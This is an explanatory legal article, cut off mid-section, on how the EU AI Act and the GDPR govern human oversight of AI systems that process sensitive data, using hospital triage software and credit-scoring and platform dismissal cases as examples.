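# Human oversight of AI systems that handle sensitive personal content: the EU AI Act and data-protection law

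## The two laws and the content they protect

Human oversight of an AI system means that people can follow what the system does while it is in use, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. European Union law requires a human check on many systems that process health records, biometric data and other sensitive personal content. The rules come mainly from the Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (the AI Act) and the General Data Protection Regulation of 2016 (the GDPR), which apply directly in every member state.

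Suppose hospital software goes through patients' records and flags one as urgent, and a nurse confirms the flag. The AI Act is concerned here with whether the people who use the software can oversee it effectively. The GDPR raises the issues of whether the nurse really decided or only approved a decision the software had already made, and whether she was entitled to open the record at all. These concerns can conflict. A nurse who sees the whole file can more easily catch a bad flag, but each additional page she reads intrudes further on the patient's privacy, and the hospital has to justify it.

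### A product law and a law of individual rights

In *EU AI Act*, a comparison for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Fazlioglu (2026) describes the AI Act as product safety regulation with a concern for individual rights added, and the GDPR as a law that sets out such rights directly.

The AI Act follows the model of EU law on toys, lifts and medical devices. The company that puts a product on the market must design it to meet fixed requirements, and must assess and document it before the first sale. The Act's requirements depend on the risk of the use. Article 5 bans some practices outright, including the use of software to infer the emotions of employees or pupils for reasons other than medicine or safety. A system can be high-risk in two ways. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring, emergency triage and much police and border work. A system is also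 high-risk if it is a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product. Only high-risk systems have to meet the human oversight requirement in Article 14. Chatbots and synthetic media generators are subject to lighter disclosure duties, and most other software to almost none.

Under Article 6(3), the provider of a system listed in Annex III may conclude that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task. The oversight duty then no longer applies. Systems that profile people do not qualify for this exemption. The European Commission wanted to free exempt providers from registering their systems in the EU database, but the Parliament and the Council refused, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). Providers must therefore still register, though with fewer details.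 They must also document their reasoning, which the authorities can ask to see.

The duties fall mainly on two parties, providers and deployers. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke, defines a provider as whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. In the example, the software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer, though a hospital that builds its own tool is both. The Act also applies to companies outside the EU if people use the system's output inside the EU. The nurse is neither a provider nor a deployer, but she becomes an overseer when the hospital assigns her that role.

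The GDPR applies when an organisation processes personal data by computer, with or without AI, and to most structured paper files. It does not sort products into classes. Its central figure is the controller, who decides why and how to process the data; a processor acts on the controller's behalf. The hospital is a controller. The software company is a processor while it only runs the system for the hospital, but becomes a controller if it reuses the records to improve its own product. Every controller needs a legal basis, and Article 6 in EUR-Lex's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) lists six: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and the controller's legitimate interests, unless the person's interests outweigh them. Even with a legal basis, the controller may use only the data that the purpose requires.

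These roles do not correspond exactly. The provider designs the screen and so determines what the nurse can see, but the hospital is responsible to the patient for the information the nurse views. A provider that only sells the software and never handles a record may have no duties under the GDPR.

### What counts as sensitive

Some personal data receive stronger protection. *Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data* prohibits processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. It also prohibits processing genetic data, biometric data to uniquely identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 9* summarizes the exceptions, which include explicit consent, vital interests, data that the person has manifestly made public, legal claims,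 substantial public interest, and health or social care.

The care exception covers the nurse, but it requires whoever handles the data to be under a duty of professional secrecy. An engineer at the software company who reads flagged records to see why the system went wrong is not covered merely because the records come from a hospital.

A controller that relies on an exception under Article 9 also needs a legal basis under Article 6, as the Court of Justice of the EU confirmed in 2023 in a case about a German health insurer's medical service. The Norwegian data protection authority, which applies the GDPR although Norway is outside the EU, fined the advertising company Xandr €8.6 million for having neither. According to a notice that Europrivacy reproduces, Xandr had processed data on Norwegian users of the dating app Grindr without a legal basis, and data concerning their sexual orientation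 without a valid exception.

That case also shows that a seemingly neutral fact, the use of an app, can disclose something protected. The Court of Justice has read Article 9 broadly on this point. Its leading judgment, from August 2022 (C-184/20), concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law under which an ethics commission published officials' declarations of interests online. These could include the name of a spouse or partner. The Court held that publishing the name was processing of special-category data, even though names are not on the Article 9 list, because a reader can infer the official's sexual orientation from it. In 2023, in a case about Meta, the Court added that it does not matter whether the inferred information is correct, or whether the company was trying to obtain it. In 2024 it treated online orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data, even where the medicine needs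 no prescription and the customer might be buying it for someone else.

These judgments are important for AI because many AI systems draw inferences. A model that works from shopping habits or postcodes may process special-category data even if nobody entered a diagnosis or a religion into it. The Court has not yet said when an inference becomes too remote to count, and with enough computing power almost any record reveals something about health or belief.

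The two laws also define biometric data differently. Under the GDPR, the data must allow or confirm the unique identification of a person. Osborne Clarke's text of the AI Act has no such condition. Software that infers a caller's mood from their voice can therefore be a high-risk biometric system under the AI Act without processing biometric data under the GDPR. If it identifies nobody and reveals nothing about health, it processes only ordinary personal data under the GDPR.

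Much private content is not on the Article 9 list. A message to a friend about money or a quarrel may contain no special-category data, yet the sender would not want a stranger to read it. A separate law, the ePrivacy Directive of 2002, covers such messages. Its Article 5 requires member states to protect the confidentiality of communications, whatever their subject, and to prohibit anyone but the users from listening in on, storing or otherwise intercepting them, unless the users consent or a law specifically authorises it. A company cannot readily rely on the GDPR's more flexible legal bases instead. In a 2025 judgment about a publisher's newsletters (C-654/23), the Court held that the conditions of Article 6 GDPR do not apply where the directive lays down specific rules.

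The GDPR also restricts automated decisions more tightly when they rely on sensitive data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, meaning one that has legal or similarly significant effects and that no human has meaningfully influenced. It has exceptions for contracts, decisions that the law authorises and explicit consent. When the decision rests on special-category data, Article 22(4) leaves only explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest, and requires safeguards in either case. A hospital therefore could not cite the needs of medical care to justify letting software rank patients by their health data without human involvement. Without the patients' explicit consent or such a law, a person, such as a nurse, would have to make the decision.

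The Law Enforcement Directive, not the GDPR, covers police work. Article 11, in the directive's *CHAPTER II Principles* (2020), prohibits solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless legislation authorises them and guarantees at least the right to human intervention. It has no exception for consent or contract. Decisions based on special-category data again require additional safeguards.

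### Both laws at once

Article 2(7) of the AI Act keeps all of this in place. Under the wording in EUR-Lex's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act "shall not affect" the GDPR, the ePrivacy Directive or the Law Enforcement Directive, with two exceptions. Article 59 lets developers reuse personal data in supervised test environments for certain systems in the public interest. Article 4a permits the use of special-category data to detect and correct bias. Until 2026 that permission covered only providers of high-risk systems, but it now extends to deployers and to other AI systems, on strict terms. An organisation may use the data only if no other data, including synthetic data, would suffice. It must pseudonymise the data, control access, share them with nobody else and delete them once it has corrected the bias. A hospital could use Article 4a to check whether its software overlooks patients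 of one ethnic group, but not to give staff a general licence to read records.

The clause does not settle how two laws can govern the same processing when they conflict. Wünschelbaum's *Without Prejudice to What?* (October 2026) addresses that problem across recent EU digital laws, most of which contain a similar clause. It argues that a sectoral law can work within the GDPR's own categories but cannot set the GDPR aside. Such a law can create a legal obligation that serves as a legal basis under Article 6, inform the weighing of interests, and occasionally rule out a legal basis. On this approach, a hospital's duty to appoint an overseer could justify giving the nurse access only to the data that the check requires, and the hospital would still need an exception under Article 9. The AI Act does not specify which data an overseer may see, so the argument seems to offer little support for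 wide access.

Wünschelbaum works for the Hamburg data protection authority but writes in his own name. There is no official guidance yet. The Commission and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, have been preparing joint guidelines on the two laws. As of June 2026, a first draft was expected soon and a final version possibly by the end of the year, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026).

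### When the duties apply

The GDPR applies in full now, while the AI Act applies in stages. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties, which matter most for human oversight. According to its recitals, this was because the technical standards that providers need and the national authorities were not ready on time.

| Rules | Apply from | Original date |
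|---|---|---|
| GDPR | 25 May 2018 | unchanged |
| AI Act: prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| AI Act: telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot or a deepfake | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| AI Act: ban on AI-made intimate images without consent and on AI-made child abuse material | 2 December 2026 | new in 2026 |
| AI Act: high-risk duties, Annex III uses | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
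| AI Act: high-risk duties, AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2027 |

In December 2026, no hospital, bank or police force is yet legally required to meet Article 14 of the AI Act or to appoint an overseer. A patient who objects that a nurse approved an AI system's output without properly reviewing it has to rely on the GDPR.

Even after the high-risk duties begin to apply, Article 111(2) exempts systems already on the market by then, unless their design later changes significantly. The relevant date is when the first unit of that type and model went on sale, so a provider can go on selling an unchanged 2026 design in 2029. Older systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. That date was already in the 2024 Act, in the paragraph on older systems, although Cooley lists it as a new, extended deadline for public-sector systems in general. A public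 hospital that buys a newly designed system after the duties begin should not rely on that deadline.

The GDPR may also change. *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on a set of amendments on 21 October 2026. The Council still has to negotiate them with the Parliament.

### Who enforces them, and the fines

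National data protection authorities enforce the GDPR. The patient can complain to one and can also sue for compensation. The AI Act relies mainly on national market surveillance authorities, the kind of body that removes unsafe toys from sale. For police, migration and justice uses, member states must give this role to the data protection authority or a body that meets equivalent conditions. Equality bodies and other bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation on a system, but since the 2026 amendment they must request it through the market surveillance authority.

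The Commission's AI Office is taking on a growing share of supervision. It alone supervises systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model and systems inside very large online platforms, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). National authorities still supervise AI in medical devices and other regulated products, even when the provider built it on its own model, as well as systems that police or border authorities provide themselves.

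Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* summarises the maximum fines under the AI Act: €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices, €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, including those of the oversight duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for misleading the authorities. The GDPR sets maximums of €20 million or 4% for breaches of Articles 6, 9 and 22, and €10 million or 2% for failures such as omitting a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which a controller must carry out before high-risk processing. The higher figure is the maximum under both laws, except that the AI Act uses the lower one for small companies. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million for breaching the AI Act's oversight duties and up to €80 million for an unlawful automated decision under the GDPR.

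Actual fines are usually far below these limits. Draft guidelines that the European Data Protection Board adopted in September 2026 would create a strong presumption in favour of a fine whenever a breach is more than minor, according to Hunton's *EDPB Publishes Guidelines on GDPR Fines and Other Corrective Powers* (2026). Under both laws, each member state decides to what extent public bodies can be fined. A public hospital may face a large fine in one country and none in another, but in both the data protection authority can order it to stop processing the data.

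## Hospital triage software under the AI Act's oversight duties

Triage is the sorting of emergency patients by urgency. A nurse usually does it within minutes of a patient's arrival, based on the complaint, the patient's age and readings such as pulse and blood pressure. The level the nurse assigns determines how long the patient waits. Triage software uses the same information, sometimes with earlier medical records, to suggest a level or rank everyone in the waiting room. Treatment may come too late for a patient it ranks too low, and ranking too many patients too high delays care for those who most need a doctor.

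Point 5(d) of Annex III makes hospital triage software high-risk, along with systems that classify emergency calls or dispatch ambulances. The resulting duties start in December 2027.

### Which tools point 5(d) covers

Under the draft examples in the European Commission's *Essential Services*, software that prioritises patients in an emergency department is high-risk even if it performs no clinical assessment or diagnosis. A chatbot that rates the urgency of messages to a mental health crisis service is also high-risk. Software that schedules appointments, identifies patients biometrically or estimates recovery times for bed planning falls outside point 5(d). A tool that shows a commander at an accident site the casualties' locations and body temperatures falls within point 5(d) but qualifies for the exemption in Article 6(3), because it presents facts without ranking anyone.

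Hogan Lovells' *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems* explains that human oversight cannot by itself justify an exemption from high-risk classification, because it does not change a system's purpose. A vendor therefore cannot avoid the classification just because a nurse confirms every ranking. A single triage module can also make a whole software suite high-risk, according to Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026). A hospital that buys a patient-flow package with a triage function should expect the oversight duties to reach beyond that function, although Hogan Lovells sees some room to leave out strictly procedural parts that run independently.

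### What the nurse must be able to see and do

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current wording of Article 14(1), which requires providers to design systems that people can "effectively" oversee during use, with suitable interface tools. Under Article 14(2), oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. In triage, the provider has to design for foreseeable misuse, which would include using software developed for adults on small children or accepting every ranking unread on a crowded night.

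Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Software that reorders the queue by itself needs stronger controls than software that suggests a triage level and waits for the nurse. The provider can build measures into the product, such as a warning that a blood pressure reading is missing. It can also identify measures for the hospital to carry out, such as an hourly check by a second nurse on low-ranked patients with chest pain. The paragraph allows "either one or both", so a provider could leave much of the work to the hospital, but hardly an override control or a stop function, which only the provider can build.

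A guide to Article 14 from Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), distinguishes two kinds of human oversight of individual actions. With a human in the loop, a person approves each action before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts and a person can reverse the action afterwards. AESIA usually recommends a human in the loop for high-risk uses, even at high volume, because harm to fundamental rights may be hard to undo. Approving each action is practical when a triage tool suggests one level per arriving patient, but software that updates the ranking every few minutes would overwhelm the nurse with approval requests. A hospital could ask the nurse to approve only changes that move a patient down the list, but moving one patient up also moves others down.

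Article 14(4) lists five things the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". It does not prescribe a screen layout, so what each of the five means for a triage nurse is open to interpretation.

**Understanding and monitoring the system (point a).** The nurse needs to know what the software can and cannot do. Much of this belongs in training, but the screen should show any limit that affects the current patient, such as that the developers did not test the software on infants or that the oxygen reading is forty minutes old. She must also be able to notice and report malfunctions, such as the software suddenly rating nearly everyone as urgent. AESIA recommends different wording for different users. A technician may want error rates, while a nurse needs a plain statement that the ranking is unreliable for this patient.

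**Staying aware of automation bias (point b).** Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The Act requires only that overseers can remain aware of this tendency, but does not directly require a design that reduces it. A general warning on the login screen might satisfy a lenient reading. A stronger design would ask the nurse to choose a triage level before showing her the software's.

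AESIA proposes a forced-error mode, which produces deliberate mistakes so that the hospital can see who notices them. In its example, software for an insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor must spot the mistake, mark it and enter the correct dose. A triage version could place a patient with a dangerously low oxygen level in the non-urgent group. AESIA restricts the mode to testing and training because a deliberate mistake in live use could lead to a real one. Nurses may therefore perform better in these exercises than at the end of a night shift.

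To interpret the output, as point (c) requires, the nurse must be able to tell whether a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of hospital admission, a 70% chance of needing intensive care, or a place on a relative scale. She also needs to know the main factors behind the ranking. AESIA suggests counterfactual explanations, which show what would have changed the result. For example, this patient would have been one level less urgent with a pulse below 100.

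Explaining a patient's rank can reveal sensitive health information. If the software raised the rank because of HIV medication or a past psychiatric admission, an explanation puts that fact on a screen that colleagues and perhaps other patients can see. The GDPR limits processing to necessary data, which favours showing the current readings first and older history only when the nurse opens it. The provider has to build this option into the software.

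**Disregarding, overriding or reversing the output (point d).** The nurse must be able to change the level, triage a patient without the software, and undo a ranking she accepted earlier. If accepting a ranking takes one click but overriding it takes a written justification, the design favours acceptance. Some record is still useful, and AESIA recommends logging both the system's proposal and the person's final decision. Letting the nurse choose from a short list of reasons would keep overriding easy and still leave a record.

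**Intervening or stopping the system (point e).** A "stop" button or similar procedure must bring the system to a halt in a safe state. A blank triage screen would not be safe, so the last confirmed order of patients should stay visible while staff switch to manual triage. AESIA calls for a means of immediate deactivation and mentions a continuity plan for recovering the process afterwards. A hospital might let any nurse stop using the software for one patient but reserve a full shutdown for the shift leader.

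One overseer is enough. The rule in Article 14(5) that two people must verify a result applies only to remote biometric identification.

### What the hospital must do

*Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, requires a deployer such as the hospital to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A nurse who needs a doctor's permission to overrule the software lacks authority. If she can overrule it herself but has no time to look at the patient, she arguably lacks support, though the Act defines neither "authority" nor "support".

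The other duties concern the running of the system:

- **Input data.** Where the hospital controls the data that go into the software, it must ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative. A ward that routinely leaves the pain score blank may breach this duty.
- **Monitoring.** If the hospital has reason to think that the software may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, and suspend use. It must report serious incidents immediately, starting with the provider.
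- **Logs.** It must keep the automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. These logs may contain health data and also show how individual nurses work.
- **Registration.** A public hospital may not use a system that is missing from the EU database.
- **Information.** It must tell patients that they are subject to the system. The paragraph makes no exception for someone who arrives unconscious. Before it introduces the software, a hospital must also inform staff representatives and the affected workers.

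Article 4 also requires every organisation that provides or uses AI, high-risk or not, to promote AI literacy among its staff. It is one of the few AI Act duties that already bind a hospital using triage software, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened it. Organisations originally had to take measures to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of literacy. They must now take measures to support its development, and need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. The recitals justify the change by the burden on organisations, particularly smaller companies. The amendment did not change Article 26, so a hospital will still need competent and trained overseers from December 2027. Until then, a short general course may be enough to comply with Article 4, even if it leaves a nurse unable to judge a triage ranking.

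Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty applies to public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, which includes public hospitals and probably most private ones that run an emergency department. The hospital must describe how and how often it will use the software, which groups of people it may affect, the specific risks of harm to them, its oversight arrangements, and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results.

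Much of this overlaps with the DPIA that the GDPR requires for large-scale processing of health data. Article 26(9) already requires hospitals to use the provider's information for the DPIA. Since 2026, Article 27(4) also lets them refer to the DPIA in the fundamental-rights assessment or copy parts of it, and the AI Office must prepare a template questionnaire that allows for this. Reusing the DPIA makes sense where the two overlap, for instance on who can open a record. But a DPIA that concentrates on security and access may contain little about whether the software ranks older women with heart attacks too low, or whether one nurse can realistically check every ranking. A hospital that mainly copies from it could miss both. Article 99(4), which lists the duties that carry the Act's standard fines, includes Article 26 but not Article 27, so for most hospitals the penalty for a missing fundamental-rights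 assessment will depend on national law.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that a deployer takes on the basis of a system listed in Annex III, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A patient who waited five hours with an undetected heart attack could ask the hospital what role the software played and what the main elements of the decision were. To answer, the hospital would need to know what the software displayed, what data it used and whether the nurse changed anything. Keeping logs for six months may not be enough, since patients often seek an explanation later than that. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right. It covers decisions in which a human took part, which the GDPR's rules on automated decisions often do not cover.

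### Between the provider and the hospital

The provider has to make oversight possible, and the hospital has to staff it.

| Oversight task | Provider | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining limits | Describes them in the instructions and on screen | Trains overseers to recognise them |
| Overriding a ranking | Builds the control | Gives nurses the authority to use it |
| Stopping the system | Builds a safe stop | Keeps manual triage ready |
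| Logs | Designs the system to record events | Keeps the logs it controls |
| Time per patient and nurses per shift | May set conditions in the instructions | Decides, subject to "necessary support" |

The division is weakest in the last row. Neither article sets a minimum time for a check or a maximum number of patients per overseer, and Article 26(3) leaves the hospital free to organise its own resources. A provider can meet Article 14 with a well-designed interface that staff have no time to use. The best legal remedy may be the instructions for use, which Article 26(1) requires the hospital to follow. They could require, for example, one trained nurse for every fifteen rankings an hour. But vendors sell triage software partly on the promise of saving staff time, so they have little reason to write such a condition.

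Providers can also lack information that hospitals need to oversee the software. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to examine recruitment software built on another company's general-purpose model. They argue that the software's provider may be unable to obtain the technical information it needs to show compliance, and that deployers may then struggle to oversee the software. They analysed the law and technology of an example system but did not measure oversight in use. Their argument plausibly applies to triage software that uses a purchased language model to read nurses' notes. Article 25(4) requires the software provider and the model supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. Since the 2026 amendment it names AI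 models expressly, and a breach can lead to a fine.

A hospital can have both the provider's and the deployer's duties. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) point out that anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk may take on the provider's obligations. A hospital that adapts a general chatbot to rank emergency patients would then be responsible for both the override control and the nurse who uses it.

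### Triage tools that are also medical devices

Software that guides the diagnosis or treatment of individual patients is usually a medical device under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. Most such software needs approval from a notified body, a private organisation that member states authorise to assess products. This requirement makes it high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, whether or not Annex III lists it.

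Osborne Clarke reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, the two routes apply in parallel to triage tools. A tool that only puts patients in order would normally fall under point 5(d) alone. If it also gives clinical guidance on individual patients, it probably falls under both. Law firms disagree about the simplest devices, which manufacturers certify themselves. Taylor Wessing thinks some may fall outside the high-risk class, whereas Osborne Clarke thinks self-certification does not take a device out of it. The disagreement does not affect emergency triage software, which Annex III covers anyway.

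The classification affects who checks the design. If a triage tool is not a medical device, its provider assesses compliance with Article 14 itself. If the tool is also a medical device that needs a notified body, the 2026 amendment confirms that the provider follows the medical device procedure, in which the notified body also examines the AI Act's requirements. The classification also affects patients' protections, because the Article 86 explanation, the duty to inform patients and the fundamental-rights assessment apply only to uses listed in Annex III. A patient whose scan goes through diagnostic software in the same hospital may have none of these protections, unless that software also falls under an Annex III use.

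According to Taylor Wessing, the final compromise rejected the Parliament's proposal to move medical devices to the part of Annex I to which most of the AI Act does not apply, so devices remain subject to both the Act and medical device law. Instead, the new Article 2(13) requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where it will limit AI Act requirements because product law already gives equivalent or better protection. The Commission may limit Article 14, but not Articles 26 or 27. It could therefore relax the provider's oversight duty for devices, but not the hospital's duty to appoint overseers. Any such limit must not reduce overall protection. This would be hard to show for automation bias, because medical device law deals with user error in general and has no express rule on over-reliance. It is also unclear from the text whether a limit for devices would apply to a triage tool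 that Annex III covers separately.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of medical device law that would make that law the main framework for AI in medical devices, with the AI Act applying only to a limited extent. The final text may differ.

### Guidance, standards and the charge of vagueness

The main objection to Article 14 is that "as appropriate and proportionate" leaves providers free to decide how much oversight is enough, and authorities unable to prove them wrong. This objection has some merit given the current guidance. Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that the Commission's draft guidelines appeared on 19 May 2026, more than three months late. The compliance company Secure Privacy reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026. None had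 appeared by early December. Even a final version will cover only which systems are high-risk. The Commission still has to issue guidelines on how to meet Articles 8 to 15 and 26, and Article 96 sets no deadline for them.

AESIA's guide is the most concrete official text on Article 14, but it is not binding. AESIA produced it with participants in a Spanish test programme, last revised it in December 2025 and plans to update it for the 2026 amendment. Some of its advice goes further than the Act. For example, the guide makes the deployer responsible for ensuring that the system conforms to the Act in use, whereas Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions, monitor the system and report. For several of the five abilities, the guide mainly refers readers to AESIA's guide on transparency.

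The relevant European standard, prEN 18229-1 on logging, transparency and human oversight, is still a draft, and AESIA listed it as under development in December 2025. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has formally recognised by publishing its reference, is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. Without such a standard, each provider has to justify its own solution.

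Even so, the objection is overstated. The phrase qualifies the list in Article 14(4), but Article 14(1) requires effective oversight without that qualification. Proportionality can also make the requirement stricter, since a wrong ranking in an emergency department can kill a patient. Authorities already enforce similar wording in the GDPR, which requires "appropriate" security measures, and companies have paid large fines for inadequate ones. Providers must also document their oversight measures, so an authority can compare the documentation with the product.

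The wording is most useful against tools that lack required features. An authority could easily establish a breach if a triage tool had no override control, or if a nurse could not tell what its score meant. A breach would be harder to establish if the tool had every required feature but worked badly in practice. Logs showing that nurses accepted thousands of rankings in a row, each within two seconds, would be strong evidence of ineffective oversight, but the provider could blame the hospital's staffing and the hospital could blame the provider's screen. To fine either, the authority would have to show which of them had failed in its own duty.

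## Credit scores and driver dismissals: when a decision counts as automated

Until the AI Act's oversight duties begin, a person who suspects nobody really checked a machine's output must rely mainly on Article 22 GDPR. It restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect someone, but it does not specify how much a human must do for a decision to fall outside it. Courts and data protection authorities have worked that out, mostly in disputes about credit and platform work. Their answers apply equally to decisions based on health records or other sensitive content.

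### Conditions, exceptions and safeguards

In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) held that Article 22 applies only when three conditions are all met (*Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)*, 2023). There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Although Article 22 is worded as an individual right, the Court read it as a prohibition, so a controller can breach it even if nobody objects.

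The GDPR does not define "decision", but Recital 71, in the preamble, gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without human intervention. Automated processing includes profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things such as someone's health, reliability or performance at work. A legal effect is a change in someone's rights, such as the end of a contract. A loan refusal may affect the applicant just as seriously without changing their rights.

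Article 22(2) lifts the prohibition in three situations: the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and a controller, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the controller must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards, and the CJEU expects these to include the same rights. The controller still needs a legal basis under Article 6.

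Human involvement therefore matters at two points, as Levitina (2024) explains in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*. If a person properly reviews the case before the decision, Article 22 does not apply. If an exception permits a fully automated decision, a person must review it afterwards if the individual asks. Levitina applies the same standard to both reviews. A bank that relies on an exception to let software refuse small loans would have to give each refused applicant access to an employee who can reverse the refusal.

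Solely automated decisions may use special-category data only with explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest. Under Recital 71, such decisions should not concern children, though Article 22 itself contains no such rule. The Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22, but the 2016 text still applies.

These rules give controllers a strong reason to show that a human took part. A decision outside Article 22 does not have to fall under one of its exceptions, and on a narrow reading the controller does not have to tell people about the software or explain its logic. Levitina points out that people who never learn about the software can hardly discover that the human review was a formality.

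### SCHUFA: the score as the decision

SCHUFA predicts whether people will repay a loan from the past behaviour of others with similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the CJEU calls OQ, after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose her data and delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. Hesse's data protection authority rejected her complaint. She took the case to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

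The CJEU held that the score was itself an automated decision where a lender "draws strongly" on it. Its main reason was that a narrower reading would leave a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to OQ. The bank might have to, but it generally does not have the information. Treating the score as mere preparation would have allowed the companies to circumvent Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

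The judgment moves the test for human involvement from the bank's refusal to the credit agency's score. If a bank employee nearly always follows the score, the agency has already taken an automated decision by producing it, even if the employee reads and signs every refusal.

As a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the CJEU's result depends on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. Presumably the same score would not be a decision if a bank used it as one item among many and often lent to people with low scores. The CJEU gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. An agency's legal position depends on how its customers use its scores, but an agency with hundreds of customers may not know how each one does.

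SCHUFA could then continue scoring only under one of the exceptions. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law provided one, because the relevant provision regulated the use of scores but not their calculation. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court. It added that a national law cannot authorise profiling that breaches the GDPR's general principles, or fix in advance how to weigh a company's interests against the individual's.

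If the score counts as the decision, the credit agency must offer human intervention. Its staff can correct a wrong entry and recalculate the score, but they cannot grant the loan.

### The explanation in Dun & Bradstreet

A person who wants to contest a decision needs to know how it came about. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a woman, CK, a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic involved. The company replied that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and invoked trade secrecy for the rest. The score it disclosed to her indicated a very good credit standing, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

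An expert for the court in Vienna thought CK should receive the data about her, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her check the answer, the company would also have had to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after her own.

In its judgment of February 2025 (C-203/22), the CJEU recognised a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision was made and of its result, but it did not adopt the expert's list. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. The company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The Court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. The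 company must explain its system even if it is complicated. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why the result it used differed from the one it had given CK.

The Court also held that a company cannot refuse access simply by invoking trade secrets. It must give the information it considers protected to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule that generally excluded access in such cases was incompatible with the GDPR.

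The judgment is useful beyond the individual request because a reviewer needs at least as much information as the person who complains. An employee who cannot tell which data lowered a score cannot judge an objection to it. Levitina notes that controllers and their reviewers may not understand the system themselves, in which case they have no explanation to give.

It is less clear whether the right extends to decisions in which software played a large part but a human decided. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), Metikoš (2023) contrasts an Amsterdam appeal court, which limited the right to solely automated decisions, with the Austrian authority, which granted a request in 2020 without that condition. Metikoš prefers the Austrian reading because software can be crucial even when a human takes the final decision. The CJEU ruled only on decisions covered by Article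 22, so it did not settle the disagreement. For systems listed in Annex III, Article 86 of the AI Act will partly fill the gap, since it also applies where a human took part.

### What Uber's staff did before closing accounts

SCHUFA concerned a company with no human in the process. A group of London drivers, supported by the British App Drivers & Couriers Union, sued the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola in Amsterdam. In one of the cases, Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and told them that the decision was final. Uber maintained that two people were involved in its process.

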